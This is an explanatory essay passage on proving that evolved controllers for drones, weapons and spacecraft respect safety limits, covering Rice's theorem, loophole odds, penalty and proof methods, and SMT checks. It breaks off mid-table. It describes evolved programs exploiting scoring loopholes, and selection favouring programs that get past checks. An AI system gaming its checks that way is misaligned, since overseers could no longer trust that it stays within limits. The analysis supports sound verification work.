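They can. Rice's theorem rules out a single method that correctly answers a question about the behavior of all programs, but programmers can still prove things about a particular program. Barlow and Oh's drone is an easy case, because the list of commands available to its program trees is enough to prove that no tree will ever order a dive.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) concludes from Rice's theorem that nobody can decide whether a sufficiently general AI has "any non-trivial alignment property", meaning roughly whether it behaves as its makers intend. This rules out a method that works for every such system, but the makers of a particular system may have built it so that a proof is possible. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*,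 start from the same theorem and stress that it concerns arbitrary programs. They advise starting with parts that have the desired property and joining them only in ways that preserve it.

A checker can also be useful without deciding every case, if it can return "unknown". Pérez-Acle's example is the verifier that examines small programs before they run inside an operating system's kernel. It allows those it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some harmless ones.

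Any trustworthy checker will reject some safe programs. For any such checker, Pérez-Acle describes a program that searches for the checker's certificate of its own safety and takes the forbidden action if it finds one. A trustworthy checker can never issue that certificate, so the program searches forever and does no harm, but the checker cannot approve it. An aircraft manufacturer could accept this, because it needs only one good controller that it can prove safe. If it can't prove a candidate safe, it can evolve another.

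The drawback is that good controllers get rejected. Pérez-Acle measured this on tiny models of programs, using the crudest possible rule. It rejects any model that contains the forbidden action anywhere, even where the action could never happen. The rule accepted 71.9 per cent of the safe models with three states, but only 47.3 per cent of those with five.

Random programs rarely hide a violation for long. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, and about 1.6 per cent were unsafe. An 8-step test missed 30 per cent of the unsafe 24-instruction programs, but a 64-step test missed only two unsafe programs across all lengths, and a 128-step test missed none. However, a program written to defeat the checker can always hide a violation for longer than the test runs.

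Evolved controllers fall somewhere between random programs and programs written to deceive a checker. Nobody designs them to deceive, but when a check decides which programs survive, selection favours the ones that get past it, as it did with Ofria's digital organisms. The reassuring figures for random programs may therefore not apply to evolved controllers.

### Finite, but far too many

Real computers have limited memory, which removes the theoretical obstacle. A computer with $m$ bits of memory has at most $2^m$ states. If a program receives no new input and runs for more steps than that, it must have returned to an earlier state, and from then on it repeats itself. A checker could therefore determine everything the program will ever do by following it for $2^m$ steps. For a controller that reads sensors, the checker would have to try every possible reading in every state, but the number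 of combinations is still finite.

Even a small controller has an enormous number of possible inputs. Melo and colleagues note that a network with an input of $L$ bits has $2^L$ possible inputs, so someone could in principle check them all. Barlow and Oh's trees can use, among other readings, the strength and direction of the radar signal and the drone's two map coordinates. If the computer stores each of these four readings as a 32-bit number, they alone have $2^{128}$, or about $3.4\times10^{38}$, combinations. At a billion a second, checking them would take about $10^{22}$ years. ALPHA takes in more than 150 inputs. Even if each could only be "high" or "low", there would be more than $10^{45}$ combinations.

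Rounding helps a good deal. Suppose an engineer records the direction to the nearest degree (360 values), the strength on a scale of 100, whether the signal is rising, falling or steady, the position to the nearest nautical mile inside the square (10,000 values) and the roll angle to the nearest degree (91 values). That makes

$$360 \times 100 \times 3 \times 10{,}000 \times 91 \approx 98 \text{ billion}$$

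situations, and a computer that checks a million a second would finish in a little over a day. But the engineer would then know what the controller does at the rounded values and not what it does between them.

A table of single moments also fails to list the loopholes, because crossing a border usually takes a series of decisions. If the controller picks one of its six roll commands each second, it can produce $6^{60}$ sequences in one minute, or about $5\times10^{46}$, and Barlow and Oh's flights last four hours. Proof methods avoid this enumeration by handling huge groups of states at once. They can work well on a suitable program, but Pérez-Acle shows that none can be both always right and always fast. For some programs with $m$ bits of memory, a checker that never errs or abstains needs on the order of $2^m$ steps.

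### How likely is evolution to find a loophole?

The risk from loopholes depends on the size of the evolutionary search as well as on what people can foresee, because a loophole that nobody has listed does harm only if the search finds it.

Suppose that one candidate in 100,000 exploits a certain loophole. A run like Barlow and Oh's, with 500 candidates per generation, scores 300,000 in all. If the candidates were independent draws, the probability that at least one exploits the loophole would be

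$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{100{,}000}\right)^{300{,}000} \approx 1-e^{-3} \approx 0.95.$$

The rate of one in 100,000 is only an illustration, since nobody can measure how common an unknown loophole is. Barlow and Oh made 50 runs for each type of radar, and repeated runs can find much rarer loopholes.

| Share of candidates with the loophole | Chance in one run (300,000 candidates) | Chance in 50 runs (15 million candidates) |
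|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 95% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 26% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 10 million | 3% | 78% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.3% | 14% |

By these figures, a list that misses even one loophole can leave a serious risk. If there are ten different loopholes, each present in one candidate in a million, together they are about as common as a single loophole at one in 100,000, so a run has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If the designers foresee and block nine, the tenth still has a 26 per cent chance of turning up in one run and is nearly certain to turn up at least once in 50 runs.

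If a loophole scores well, selection spreads it through the population. Barlow and Oh's tournaments compare two candidates at a time. If a share $q$ of the population has a loophole that beats everything else, its share among the chosen parents will be about $1-(1-q)^2$, which is nearly double when $q$ is small. If every child inherited the loophole intact, it would spread from one candidate in 500 to about 64 per cent of the population after nine rounds. Crossover would slow this by breaking up the loophole in some children. Selection can also help evolution find the loophole, because if a partial version already scores a little better than its rivals, later generations start from candidates that nearly have it.

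The independence assumption fails because, after the first generation, candidates are mostly altered copies and recombinations of earlier ones. A population of 500 may therefore amount to a few families that behave in similar ways. If no family is close to the loophole, the run explores far fewer truly different programs than 300,000, and the real chance may be well below 95 per cent, though it may be higher if one family is close. Separate runs that start from fresh random populations come closer to independence.

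The 95 per cent is also the chance that the loophole appears somewhere in the run, but people fly only one controller from that run. If the loophole had no effect on the score, the chance that the chosen controller contains it would stay near one in 100,000. The calculation is therefore alarming mainly for loopholes that raise the score.

Even a count of programs understates how much some newer systems search. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* describes a mode of AlphaEvolve in which each evolved program is itself a search procedure with a fixed time limit, perhaps 100 seconds. One program can try millions of mathematical constructions in that time. The language model may propose only thousands of programs, but the scoring function must have no loophole that any of their constructions could exploit.

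### Obvious afterwards

Many loopholes look obvious once someone has explained them. Programmers have known for decades that numbers can overflow, and any experimenter could have guessed that a test with fixed inputs is easy to recognise. So perhaps more careful researchers could have written the full list.

Programmers can list some loopholes in advance because known kinds of error recur, and making a checklist of them takes little effort. The AlphaEvolve developers' list of known loopholes caught many of the usual ones, though others still got through. But Lehman and colleagues warn of hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was once it has happened. Their stories can't show what a careful team would have foreseen, because the researchers wrote down the loopholes after finding them. In a fair test, engineers would write their list before the run and then compare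 it with what evolution produced.

Recognising a bad solution is also much easier than ruling it out beforehand. One evolved design for an optical system met its formal specification and performed twice as well as earlier designs, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. Any optical engineer would reject that immediately. Lehman and colleagues explain that experts find some solutions so ridiculous that they never think to exclude them.

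Even if each loophole were foreseeable, the designers would need to foresee all of them and know that they had. They could not tell from the list alone whether it was complete.

### Excluding an outcome without listing the routes to it

In *Artificial Intelligence Approaches To UCAV Autonomy*, Husain and Porter (2017) propose a neural network that would learn to fly a combat drone by reinforcement learning. They consider hand-written rules inadequate because human designers may be unable to imagine every situation the aircraft could meet. They admit that nobody may be able to guarantee exactly what a system that keeps learning will do, so they add a filter that puts a hard boundary around the actions it can take. The paper reports no tests of this design, but the guarantee would depend on the filter rather than on the network, whose behavior nobody can predict.

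For example, Barlow and Oh's autopilot holds the drone at 80 knots, and a flight lasts four hours, so the drone can travel at most 320 nautical miles. If the nearest border is 400 miles from the launch point, the drone cannot cross it, whatever the evolved tree commands. This guarantee covers every tree that evolution could produce, so programmers don't need to list the loopholes or understand the tree.

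The guarantee does depend on the model of the world. In a steady tailwind of 25 knots, the same drone would cover 420 miles. It also depends on the specification. If the specification mentions only the aircraft, the drone can fire a missile across the border without breaking a rule.

Most useful limits are tighter than this, and proving them requires specifying more about what the controller may do. Melo and colleagues suggest a "judge", a function that checks each output and replaces any it rejects with one known to be acceptable. Every output that leaves the system then satisfies the judge, however the network inside was made, as long as the network always finishes its calculation. They concede that the main difficulty is now defining the judge. They also warn that the guarantee may not hold when the system runs in a loop, as an autopilot does. A judge that checks one roll command at a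 time could accept every command in a series that carries the aircraft over the border.

Programmers can also easily exclude the wrong thing. Researchers disabled only the command that opens and closes a robot arm's gripper, expecting that the arm would be unable to grip a box, but it gripped the box another way.

Even when a proof excludes an outcome, people still have to search for false assumptions. This is usually easier than searching the evolved program, because people wrote the assumptions down and can test them one by one, whereas nobody wrote the program. But people can fail to write down an assumption. In 1997, students at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a contest of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One evolved player won many games by choosing squares so far away that its opponents' programs ran out of memory and crashed. A proof based on the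 rules of the game could have covered every position on the board and still missed this, because the opponents' memory isn't part of the rules.

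## Can safety limits be built into the evolution itself?

Designers can build a safety limit into an evolutionary algorithm in three ways. They can deduct points from candidates that break the limit, discard those candidates, or have a computer prove, before each candidate flies, that it will stay within the limit. Only a proof covers situations that the simulator never produced, but it is only as reliable as the mathematical model it uses.

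### When breaking the limit pays

Suppose a drone scores 100 points for each target it reaches and loses points for every second it spends across a border. One candidate controller stays inside the border and reaches two targets. Two other candidates cross the border and reach a third target.

| Candidate | Targets reached | Seconds across the border | Score at 5 points a second | Score at 10 points a second | Score at 30 points a second |
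|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays inside | 2 | 0 | 200 | 200 | **200** |
| Long crossing | 3 | 12 | 240 | 180 | −60 |
| Short crossing | 3 | 4 | **280** | **260** | 180 |

With a penalty of 5 or 10 points a second, the candidate that makes the short crossing scores higher than the one that obeys the limit. At 30 points a second the obedient candidate scores higher, but a crossing shorter than 3.3 seconds would still raise a candidate's score, because the penalty would be less than the 100 points gained from the third target.

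A flat penalty of 1,000 points for any crossing removes that gap, but a rare crossing can still pay. Barlow and Oh averaged each score over 30 flights. If hugging the border gains 40 points on every flight, and a gust pushes the drone across on one flight in 30, the penalty costs about 33 points per flight and the candidate comes out 7 points ahead. In general, a risky habit pays when

$$g > pP$$

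where $g$ is the gain per flight, $p$ the probability of a crossing and $P$ the penalty. Even with a penalty of a million points, the habit pays if it leads to a crossing less than once in 25,000 flights.

Designers therefore have to guess how large to make the penalty. *A Constraint-Handling Technique for Genetic Algorithms using a Violation Factor* (2016) warns that a wrong choice may lead the search to a solution that breaks the limit. *Tackling Unit Commitment and Load Dispatch Problems Considering All Constraints* (2019) describes another option, which is to start with almost no penalty and raise it over the generations, so that the search can get started before the limit has much effect.

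Experiments with simulated robots suggest that including a safety term in the score often fails to make a controller reliably safe. Curcio, Mancini and Tronci (2026), in *SMC-ES*, tested 25 ready-made controllers for walking and hopping robots. Nearly all had been trained by reinforcement learning with a reward that included a bonus for staying in a safe posture. To pass, a controller had to get through a long series of random scenarios without leaving that posture, and 19 of the 25 failed.

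They also looked at six tasks in which a robot is rewarded for moving faster but must stay below a speed limit. In published results for eight reinforcement-learning methods designed to reduce violations, the average violation was zero in only two of the 48 combinations of method and task. None of the methods is claimed to guarantee zero violations, but a limit on weapon release has to hold every time.

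### Smaller mutations near a stall

In *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Gavra and van Kampen (2024) changed the mutations as well as the score. They evolved neural networks that moved the elevator, ailerons and rudder of a simulated Cessna Citation II, a small business jet, to follow commanded pitch and roll angles. Populations of 10 or 50 networks evolved alongside one trained by reinforcement learning. In each generation, a copy of that network replaced the worst member of the population. A network lost more points the earlier it crashed the aircraft.

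The "safety-informed" method gets its name from how it mutates the networks. It records moments when the roll reached 60 degrees or when the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) reached 11 degrees, which is close to a stall. Before mutating a network, it measures how strongly each connection affects the network's commands at those moments, then makes smaller random changes to the connections with the strongest effect.

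The offspring therefore behaves much like its parent near danger. This protects a good response from a damaging mutation, but it would also preserve a bad response. Gavra and van Kampen acknowledge that the method discourages unsafe exploration but does not guarantee safety.

The researchers evolved the networks in one flight condition and tested them in ten cases: the original condition, six faults such as iced wings, and three changes in speed, height or weather. The method tracked the commands better than reinforcement learning alone in every case except a rudder stuck at 15 degrees. When a fault limited the ailerons to one degree of movement, the best network from the population of 50 had a 45 per cent smaller error.

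The advantage is less clear than the nine-out-of-ten result makes it appear. With a weakened elevator, the difference was 6.4 per cent and could have been chance. The population of 50 also trained on five times as many simulated steps as the alternative. Tracking error measures how closely the aircraft follows its commands, not how often it passes 11 or 60 degrees.

### Discarding every violator

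A stricter designer can discard any candidate that breaks the limit, a rule researchers call the death penalty. No number of targets can then make up for crossing the border. But the algorithm gets no information from discarded candidates, so it can't distinguish one that strayed a metre over the border from one that flew beyond it for an hour. *A Review on Constraint Handling Techniques for Population-based Algorithms* (2022) lists the drawbacks as many wasted evaluations, a low success rate and a lack of diversity in the population.

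The rule also misses a candidate that would cross the border only in a wind stronger than any in the simulator. Even if the simulator can produce the dangerous situation, a candidate that crosses the border on one flight in 100 has a 74 per cent chance of completing 30 flights without crossing it.

### Tiny networks under hard constraints

In *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control*, Cao, Curcio and colleagues (2026) combined a penalty with rejection and random checks to evolve very small neural networks for two tasks. The first was balancing a pole on a moving cart, keeping the cart within 35 centimetres of the centre and the pole within 0.8 radians (about 46 degrees) of upright. The second was flying a four-rotor drone to a commanded position, with limits on its position, speed, tilt and rate of rotation.

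They describe the limits as hard constraints, but during evolution the limits enter the score as a penalty:

$$h = J - \sum_{k}\left(\lambda_k C_k + \frac{\mu_k}{2}C_k^2\right)$$

Here $J$ is the reward and $C_k$ is the total amount by which the candidate exceeds limit $k$. The algorithm adjusts the weights $\lambda_k$ and $\mu_k$ as it runs, so the designer doesn't have to guess them.

The computer then rejects any network that breaks even one limit in a fixed set of scenarios. If a network passes, the computer tests it in new random scenarios. If it fails in any of them, the computer adds those scenarios to the fixed set and resumes the evolution. A network that passes both tests receives a statistical certificate, which gives 99 per cent confidence that the network will break a limit or fall short of its promised performance in at most 1 per cent of scenarios.

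Cao and colleagues tried five network sizes at two control rates and compared evolution with reinforcement learning. They also tried adding each network's commands to those of a conventional controller.

| Task and commands per second | Evolved network | Evolved network plus conventional controller | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning plus conventional controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
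| Pole, 50 | 5 of 5 passed | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Pole, 100 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Drone, 50 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Drone, 100 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Evolution did much better, even though the reinforcement-learning networks faced an easier check, which covered only the safety limits and a smaller range of starting conditions.

Cao and colleagues then flew the best certified networks on a real drone in an indoor cage. The network that evolved without a conventional controller completed the course. The one combined with a conventional controller had passed every check in simulation, but it crashed at both control rates. They blame the conventional controller, whose design relied on an approximate model of the drone. The certificate was correct for the simulator, but the real drone behaved differently.

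The certificate would be weak for a weapon even if the simulator were perfect. A failure rate of 1 per cent allows about ten violations in 1,000 missions. The certificate also covers only flights of a fixed length, under the conditions from which the scenarios were drawn.

The large advantage of random checks over proof is that they can cover a wider range of conditions. In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) started with a range in which they could certify a conventional controller mathematically, then widened it for as long as an evolved network kept passing the random checks. For the drone, the final range was 224 times as large as the certified one.

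### What a tether taught a real drone

Evolving controllers on a real aircraft avoids the need for a simulator, but bad candidates can wreck the aircraft. Howard and Elfes (2019) used a tether to prevent this in *A Staged Approach to Evolving Real-world UAV Controllers*. Their algorithm tuned the 18 numbers in a standard autopilot formula on a six-rotor drone while a fan blew air at it. Each candidate had a minute to fly between set positions and earned points 250 times a second according to how steadily and accurately it flew.

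Software ended the flight if the drone tilted too far, moved too fast or pulled on the tether. The last rule stopped candidates from using the tether to balance. A candidate kept the points it had earned before the cut-off but could earn no more.

Howard and Elfes ran ten experiments with a 22-centimetre tether. In ten others, they switched from that tether to a 62-centimetre one once one candidate had flown the whole course. They then flew the best controller from each experiment 20 times around an unfamiliar course on the longer tether. All ten controllers from the two-stage method coped, and their average score was about 91,800. The ten evolved only on the short tether averaged about 69,800. Five of them struggled, and many of those began to oscillate.

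The short tether had kept the drone in a small space close to the floor, where a rotor produces extra thrust. The usual formula for this ground effect is

$$\frac{T}{T_\infty}=\frac{1}{1-\left(\frac{R}{4z}\right)^2}$$

where $T$ is the thrust at height $z$, $T_\infty$ is the thrust far from the ground at the same power, and $R$ is the rotor's radius. At a height of one radius the drone gets nearly 7 per cent more thrust, but at two radii it gets less than 2 per cent. A controller that evolves near the floor can come to rely on the extra thrust.

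The tether protected the drone, but it also kept the controllers out of situations they would meet later. A simulated border can do the same. If every flight ends at the border, no controller's score depends on what it would do beyond it. If the wind then carried the real aircraft across, it would turn back only by luck. A safety monitor that takes over during evolution could have a similar effect.

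### Proving each candidate safe before it flies

*How to Evolve Safe Control Strategies* (Greenwood and Song, 2002) proposed a method for spacecraft that must adapt to damage or unexpected conditions when instructions from Earth would arrive too late. The spacecraft would evolve new control strategies and try them on itself. Since one bad strategy could destroy it, a computer would have to prove each strategy safe before the spacecraft tried it.

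Each candidate is a finite-state machine, a controller that is always in one of a limited number of states and follows fixed rules for moving between them. Engineers write the safety limit in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what may happen over time. For a drone, the limit might be

$$\mathrm{AG}\,\neg f$$

where $f$ means "the drone fires without permission" and $\neg$ means "not". A means "on every possible path" and G means "at every moment", so the formula forbids unauthorised fire in every possible future.

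The computer checks this by working backwards. It starts with the set of forbidden states, $Y_0$, and repeatedly adds every state that can lead into the set in one step:

$$Y_{i+1}=\mathrm{Pre}(Y_i)\cup Y_i$$

$\mathrm{Pre}(Y_i)$ is the set of states that can reach $Y_i$ in one step. When $Y_i$ stops growing, it contains every state from which the controller could ever reach a forbidden one. The candidate is safe if none of its starting states is in this final set.

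Here is an invented drone controller with five states. It starts in Patrol.

| State | What happens next |
|---|---|
| Patrol | Goes to Track if it sees a target |
| Track | Goes to Ask if it identifies the target, or back to Patrol if it loses it |
| Ask | Fires and returns to Patrol if the answer is yes; returns to Patrol if the answer is no; goes to Override if no answer comes within 30 seconds |
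| Override | Goes to Unauthorised fire |
| Unauthorised fire (forbidden) | Returns to Patrol |

The search runs as follows.

1. $Y_0$ contains only Unauthorised fire.
2. Override leads there, so $Y_1$ adds Override.
3. Ask can lead to Override, so $Y_2$ adds Ask.
4. Track can lead to Ask, so $Y_3$ adds Track.
5. Patrol can lead to Track, so $Y_4$ adds Patrol, the starting state.

The candidate is unsafe, and the algorithm discards it. A thousand simulated flights with a perfect radio link would not have revealed the fault.

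Now suppose a mutation changes one rule, so that Ask returns to Patrol when no answer comes. The search again starts from Unauthorised fire and adds Override, but no other state now leads to Override. The set stops growing without reaching Patrol, so the candidate is safe. The candidate still contains the forbidden state but can never enter it. Pérez-Acle's crudest rule, which rejects any program that contains a forbidden action, would have rejected this one.

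The search is fast because its running time grows in proportion to the number of states and the length of the formula. Greenwood and Song note that similar checks had already handled systems with hundreds of thousands of states. Their paper is a two-page proposal and reports no experiment. *Intrinsic evolution of safe control strategies for autonomous spacecraft* (Greenwood, 2004) presents the method at greater length, with a numerical example.

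Greenwood and Song accept that this kind of check cannot guarantee safety if the model leaves out details of the real system. They argue that their model leaves nothing out, because the state machine is the entire control strategy. The state machine does capture the whole strategy, but it doesn't describe the spacecraft or its surroundings. In the drone example, a faulty radio might turn a "no" into a "yes", and the controller would then fire without violating the property that was proved.

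Their check also gives only a yes or a no, so it discards a nearly safe candidate along with a hopeless one. Katz and Peled's *MCGP* describes a tool for evolving ordinary software that scores each program by how far it satisfies its specification. The score can guide the search without weakening the limit, as long as the designers accept only a program with a complete proof. A run may end without such a program, and Katz and Peled (2014) say in *Synthesis of Parametric Programs using Genetic Programming and Model Checking* that their method doesn't always succeed.

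### Proofs about motion

A border is harder to handle than a firing rule, because an aircraft's position varies continuously and can't be listed as a few states. In *Formal controller synthesis for hybrid systems using genetic programming*, Verdier and Mazo (2020) therefore evolve each controller together with a formula $V$ that serves as evidence of its safety. $V$ must be zero or less wherever the aircraft may start, above zero all along the border, and always decreasing as the aircraft flies toward its goal. Since $V$ can't rise above zero on the way, the aircraft can't reach the border.

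Take a drone that must stay within 1 kilometre of the centre of a corridor. It starts at most 0.5 kilometres off centre, and its goal is to get within 0.1. If $x$ is its distance from the centre, let the controller steer it back at $x$ kilometres per minute, and let $V=x^2-0.5$. At the start, $V$ is at most $0.25-0.5=-0.25$. At the limit it is $1-0.5=0.5$. In between, it changes at the rate

$$\frac{dV}{dt}=2x\times(-x)=-2x^2,$$

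which is at most −0.02 until the drone reaches its goal. All three conditions hold, so the drone cannot leave the corridor, and nobody had to simulate a flight.

But the proof assumes still air, and a steady crosswind of 72 kilometres an hour would push the drone over the limit. Engineers can include a range of winds in the model, but then the controller has to keep the drone within the limit in all of them.

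In Verdier and Mazo's method, a program called a solver tries to prove the conditions for every point in the region. If it can't, it returns points where the conditions fail or nearly fail, and evolution continues with those points added to its tests. A candidate gets the maximum score only when the solver has proved every condition. The first five systems they applied the method to, including a pendulum and a pendulum on a cart, have two or three variables each, whereas the drone that Cao and colleagues flew has twelve. The method may also fail to find a solution that exists.

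Recent work still limits what evolution can change. *Proof-Carrying Evolution* (2026) accepts candidates only if they pass certificate checks, but its search adjusts only the numbers in a controller and a certificate whose structures people chose in advance. The paper notes that systems such as AlphaEvolve, which rewrite whole programs, score them by trial, without proving anything about the code they keep.

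### What still gets through

A penalty fails when a violation adds more to a controller's score than the penalty subtracts. Discarding controllers that break a limit misses violations in situations that the simulator rarely or never produces, and a proof does not cover anything its model omits. Using all three would help with many faults, but not with one that is missing from both the simulator and the model because nobody thought of it, such as a radio that turns "no" into "yes".

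A safety guarantee may also no longer hold if the controller changes after evolution. Engineers often shrink a finished network to fit on a small computer, and Cao and colleagues warn that this invalidates any statistical guarantee the original network had. A controller that keeps learning in flight, as ALPHA's makers planned, raises the same problem. The check would need to be repeated on board after every change, before the new version took control, as Greenwood and Song proposed for spacecraft.

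## Can a finished controller be proved to respect a limit?

A finished controller can be proved to respect a limit if it has a suitable form and the limit concerns what it does at a single moment. Proving that a whole flight will stay within a limit is much harder, and the published proofs about evolved controllers that handle weapons fall far short of that.

Once engineers freeze an evolved controller, the difficulty of proving that it respects a limit depends heavily on its form, not on the random process that produced it. Barlow and Oh's program trees are the easiest case because each route through a tree is a short list of tests followed by an action, so a computer can check every route. Fuzzy rule sets and neural networks combine many partial answers into one number, so engineers first have to turn them into formulas.

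### From fuzzy rules to formulas

Take an invented drone with one input, its distance $d$ from a wall in metres, and one output, its turn rate $r$ in degrees per second. A positive rate turns it away from the wall. Two of its rules are "if the wall is near, turn away at 10" and "if the wall is at a middle distance, turn towards it at 14". A wall at 0 metres counts as entirely near and a wall at 100 metres as entirely middling. In between, the weight of the first rule falls steadily from 1 to 0 while the weight of the second rises from 0 to 1. The controller's output is therefore

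$$r = 10\left(1-\frac{d}{100}\right)-14\left(\frac{d}{100}\right)=10-0.24d.$$

Suppose the safety limit is that the drone must turn away whenever it is closer than 50 metres. To check this, an engineer looks for a distance that breaks the limit, which is one that satisfies both $0\le d<50$ and $10-0.24d\le 0$. Every distance from about 41.7 metres to just under 50 does. At 45 metres, for instance, the drone turns towards the wall. Tests at 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 metres would all have passed.

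If the engineer weakens the second rule to "turn towards it at 2", the formula becomes $r=10-0.12d$, which stays positive up to 83 metres. No distance now satisfies both conditions, so the limit holds at every distance below 50 metres, including those that nobody would have tested.

The program that does this is called an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver. It searches for values that make a set of logical and arithmetic statements all true at the same time. If no such values exist, it can often prove that.

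Arnett, Cook and colleagues, in *Fuzzy Logic Controller Stability Analysis Using a Satisfiability Modulo Theories Approach*, used a solver on a fuzzy controller that balances a pendulum upright. They had tuned the controller partly with a genetic algorithm, a common type of evolutionary algorithm. It has two inputs with seven grades each, which makes 49 rules. At most two grades of each input apply at once, so the rules divide the possible inputs into 36 regions, each with a formula of the same shape:

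$$T=K_1e+K_2\dot e+K_{12}e\dot e+K_c$$

Here $T$ is the turning force, $e$ is the error in the pendulum's angle, $\dot e$ is how fast the error is changing, and the $K$s are constants for that region. The solver proved that the controller never pushes the pendulum further over when it is already leaning and still falling. When the researchers planted a bad rule to test the method, the solver found it.

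The attempt to prove that the pendulum always settles upright failed. It relied on an energy-like quantity that should never increase. A simulation that sampled many points found no increase, but the solver found increases in eight of the 36 regions. Another 5,000 simulated runs from those regions suggested that the pendulum was stable anyway. The controller may well be safe, and a proof using a different quantity might succeed.

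### What the ALPHA paper claims

The ALPHA paper lists verification among the main strengths of fuzzy control. Ernest and Cohen explain that ALPHA's rule sets can be converted at any time into logical formulas, which a solver can then check for all possible starting conditions at once. They also say that the same algorithm runs the rule sets and produces the formulas. This is an advantage because a proof about a translated copy may not hold for the controller itself if the translation contains a mistake.

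But the paper does not name any property that anyone had proved about ALPHA. It lists no safety limits and describes no counterexample or repair. It cites successful work on the stability of other fuzzy systems, but says that stability matters less for ALPHA than sensitivity or robustness, and gives no results for ALPHA on any of the three. Research Outreach's *Improving the safety of unmanned aerial systems* (2022) includes a statement from the team that credits ALPHA with "formal verification of certain safety-critical aspects", but the statement does not identify those aspects.

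A proof about the fuzzy rules alone would also leave out part of the controller. Ernest and Cohen note that designers can put other algorithms and common-sense rules into such a tree, and that evolution adjusts ALPHA's thresholds and formations. A proof that ALPHA never fires without permission would have to cover all the code that can lead to a shot.

### A drone in a corridor

Two later studies by members of the same team do name their properties. Arnett, Ernest and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of a Genetic Fuzzy System for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Navigation*, worked on an evolved controller for a drone that has to reach targets without leaving a corridor of airspace. Research Outreach describes what is evidently the same study. The simulated drone had five distance sensors on its front and sides, and the team wrote four properties for it:

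- At its lowest or highest speed, the drone never receives a command that it can't carry out.
- It does not begin a turn when the front sensor shows too little room.
- It turns away from a wall when a side sensor reads less than 50 metres.
- If it is flying straight along the middle of a straight corridor, it carries on in level flight.

The controller navigated many scenarios, but formal verification showed that it violated several of the four properties. Research Outreach doesn't specify which ones, and lists the repairs as future work.

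A violation does not always mean the controller is at fault. *Formal Verification of an Autonomy Architecture for Unmanned Aircraft* (2024) lists three possible causes: a flaw in the design, a model that misrepresents the design, or a specification that fails to express what its writer meant. The corridor properties, at least as Research Outreach words them, could be an example of the last. In a corridor 80 metres wide, a drone in the middle is 40 metres from both walls. The third property requires it to turn away from each wall and the fourth requires it to fly straight on, so no controller could satisfy both. The full specification may exclude such narrow corridors, but only if its writer thought to do so.

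### A tank that fires on its own side

The fullest account involves weapons, but only in the video game StarCraft 2. *Formal verification of Fuzzy-based XAI for Strategic Combat Game* (Ernest, Arnett and Phillips, 2023) describes a fuzzy tree evolved to command six marines, a medical aircraft and a tank against 16 fast-moving aliens. Ernest, Arnett and Phillips all worked for Thales, which sells the software they used. When the game's own software controls both sides, the human side loses, with at least seven aliens surviving on average.

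The tank is the main danger to its own side, because its shells injure everyone near the target. The controller scores each possible target from 0 to 1, and the tank fires at the highest-scoring one only if its score exceeds 0.5.

The fitness function rewarded surviving marines and the whole force's remaining health, and subtracted the aliens' remaining health. In each of 50 generations, 60 candidates fought three battles each, for a total of 9,000 battles. Each candidate received the lowest of its three scores, so that one lucky battle couldn't make a weak candidate look good. The best controller won with four marines alive. Ernest and colleagues then checked it against four properties. The table gives health as a fraction of full health.

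| Property | Result for the evolved controller | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| A marine with health above 0.75 who is not under attack gets a healing score below 0.25 | Violated: a marine in perfect health scored 0.3 | Changed the output of one rule from "low" to "very low" |
| If one marine has already chosen a target with health below 0.15, other marines score that target below 0.25 | Held | None needed |
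| If a shell would injure friendly units and the weakest of them has health between 0.15 and 0.40, the tank fires only if the shot is very effective (0.75 or more) | Violated: the tank would fire a shot of effectiveness 0.5 near a marine with health 0.25 | Lowered the outputs of the rules that judge a shot's safety |
| The tank never fires if the shell would injure a friendly unit | Violated in the same situation | Retuned the rules by hand |

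After the repairs, the checker proved that each of the four properties held for every possible input. Before the repairs, the controller had broken three of them, even though the fitness function had rewarded the health of the tank's own side throughout its 9,000 battles.

The first repair improved performance. In a small staged battle, the original controller healed a slightly hurt marine while a more seriously wounded one died. With the corrected rule, both survived.

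Ernest and colleagues tested the tank's two limits in another battle, with one tank, two marines and six aliens. Under the original rules, the tank's fire killed both marines, but the tank survived and the game counted this as a victory. With the third property enforced, the tank killed one marine and then held its fire, and the other marine killed the last alien. With the stricter fourth property enforced, the tank never hit its own side, but the aliens killed both marines and the mission failed. The paper does not report how well the repaired controllers did in the original battle against 16 aliens.

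The tank killed that one marine without breaking the third property, which covers only marines with health between 0.15 and 0.40. This marine's health had already fallen below 0.15. The proof was correct, but the specification left out the most badly wounded marines.

The healing property has a different gap because it limits a marine's score, while the medical aircraft heals whoever has the highest score. If an unhurt marine scored 0.2 and everyone else scored 0.1, the aircraft would still heal the unhurt marine.

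Choosing a controller structure that is easier to verify can also mean giving up some performance. Ernest and colleagues used six small rule sets with 150 rules in total. Merging the tank's three sets into one raised its rule count from 75 to 625. The merged version scored slightly higher in a single run, but they kept the three sets because the merged one would be harder to verify and explain. A single rule set for the entire force would have needed about 39 million rules, too many for their computer's memory. A reduced version with about 4 million rules performed much worse.

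### Neural networks, one case at a time

Solvers can check neural networks too. In many networks, each neuron outputs zero until its input passes a threshold, then rises in a straight line. The network therefore follows a simple formula as long as no neuron switches on or off, and a solver can examine each combination of active neurons separately.

Imagine a network with two such neurons that steers a drone near a border. Its input $x$ is the distance to the border in kilometres, and a positive output $r$ turns the drone away from the border:

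$$n_1=\max(0,\,x-0.4),\qquad n_2=\max(0,\,x-0.6),\qquad r=1-6n_1+12n_2$$

The limit is that the drone must turn away whenever it is within 1 kilometre.

| Distance (km) | Active neurons | Formula | Lowest output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.4 | Neither | $r=1$ | 1 |
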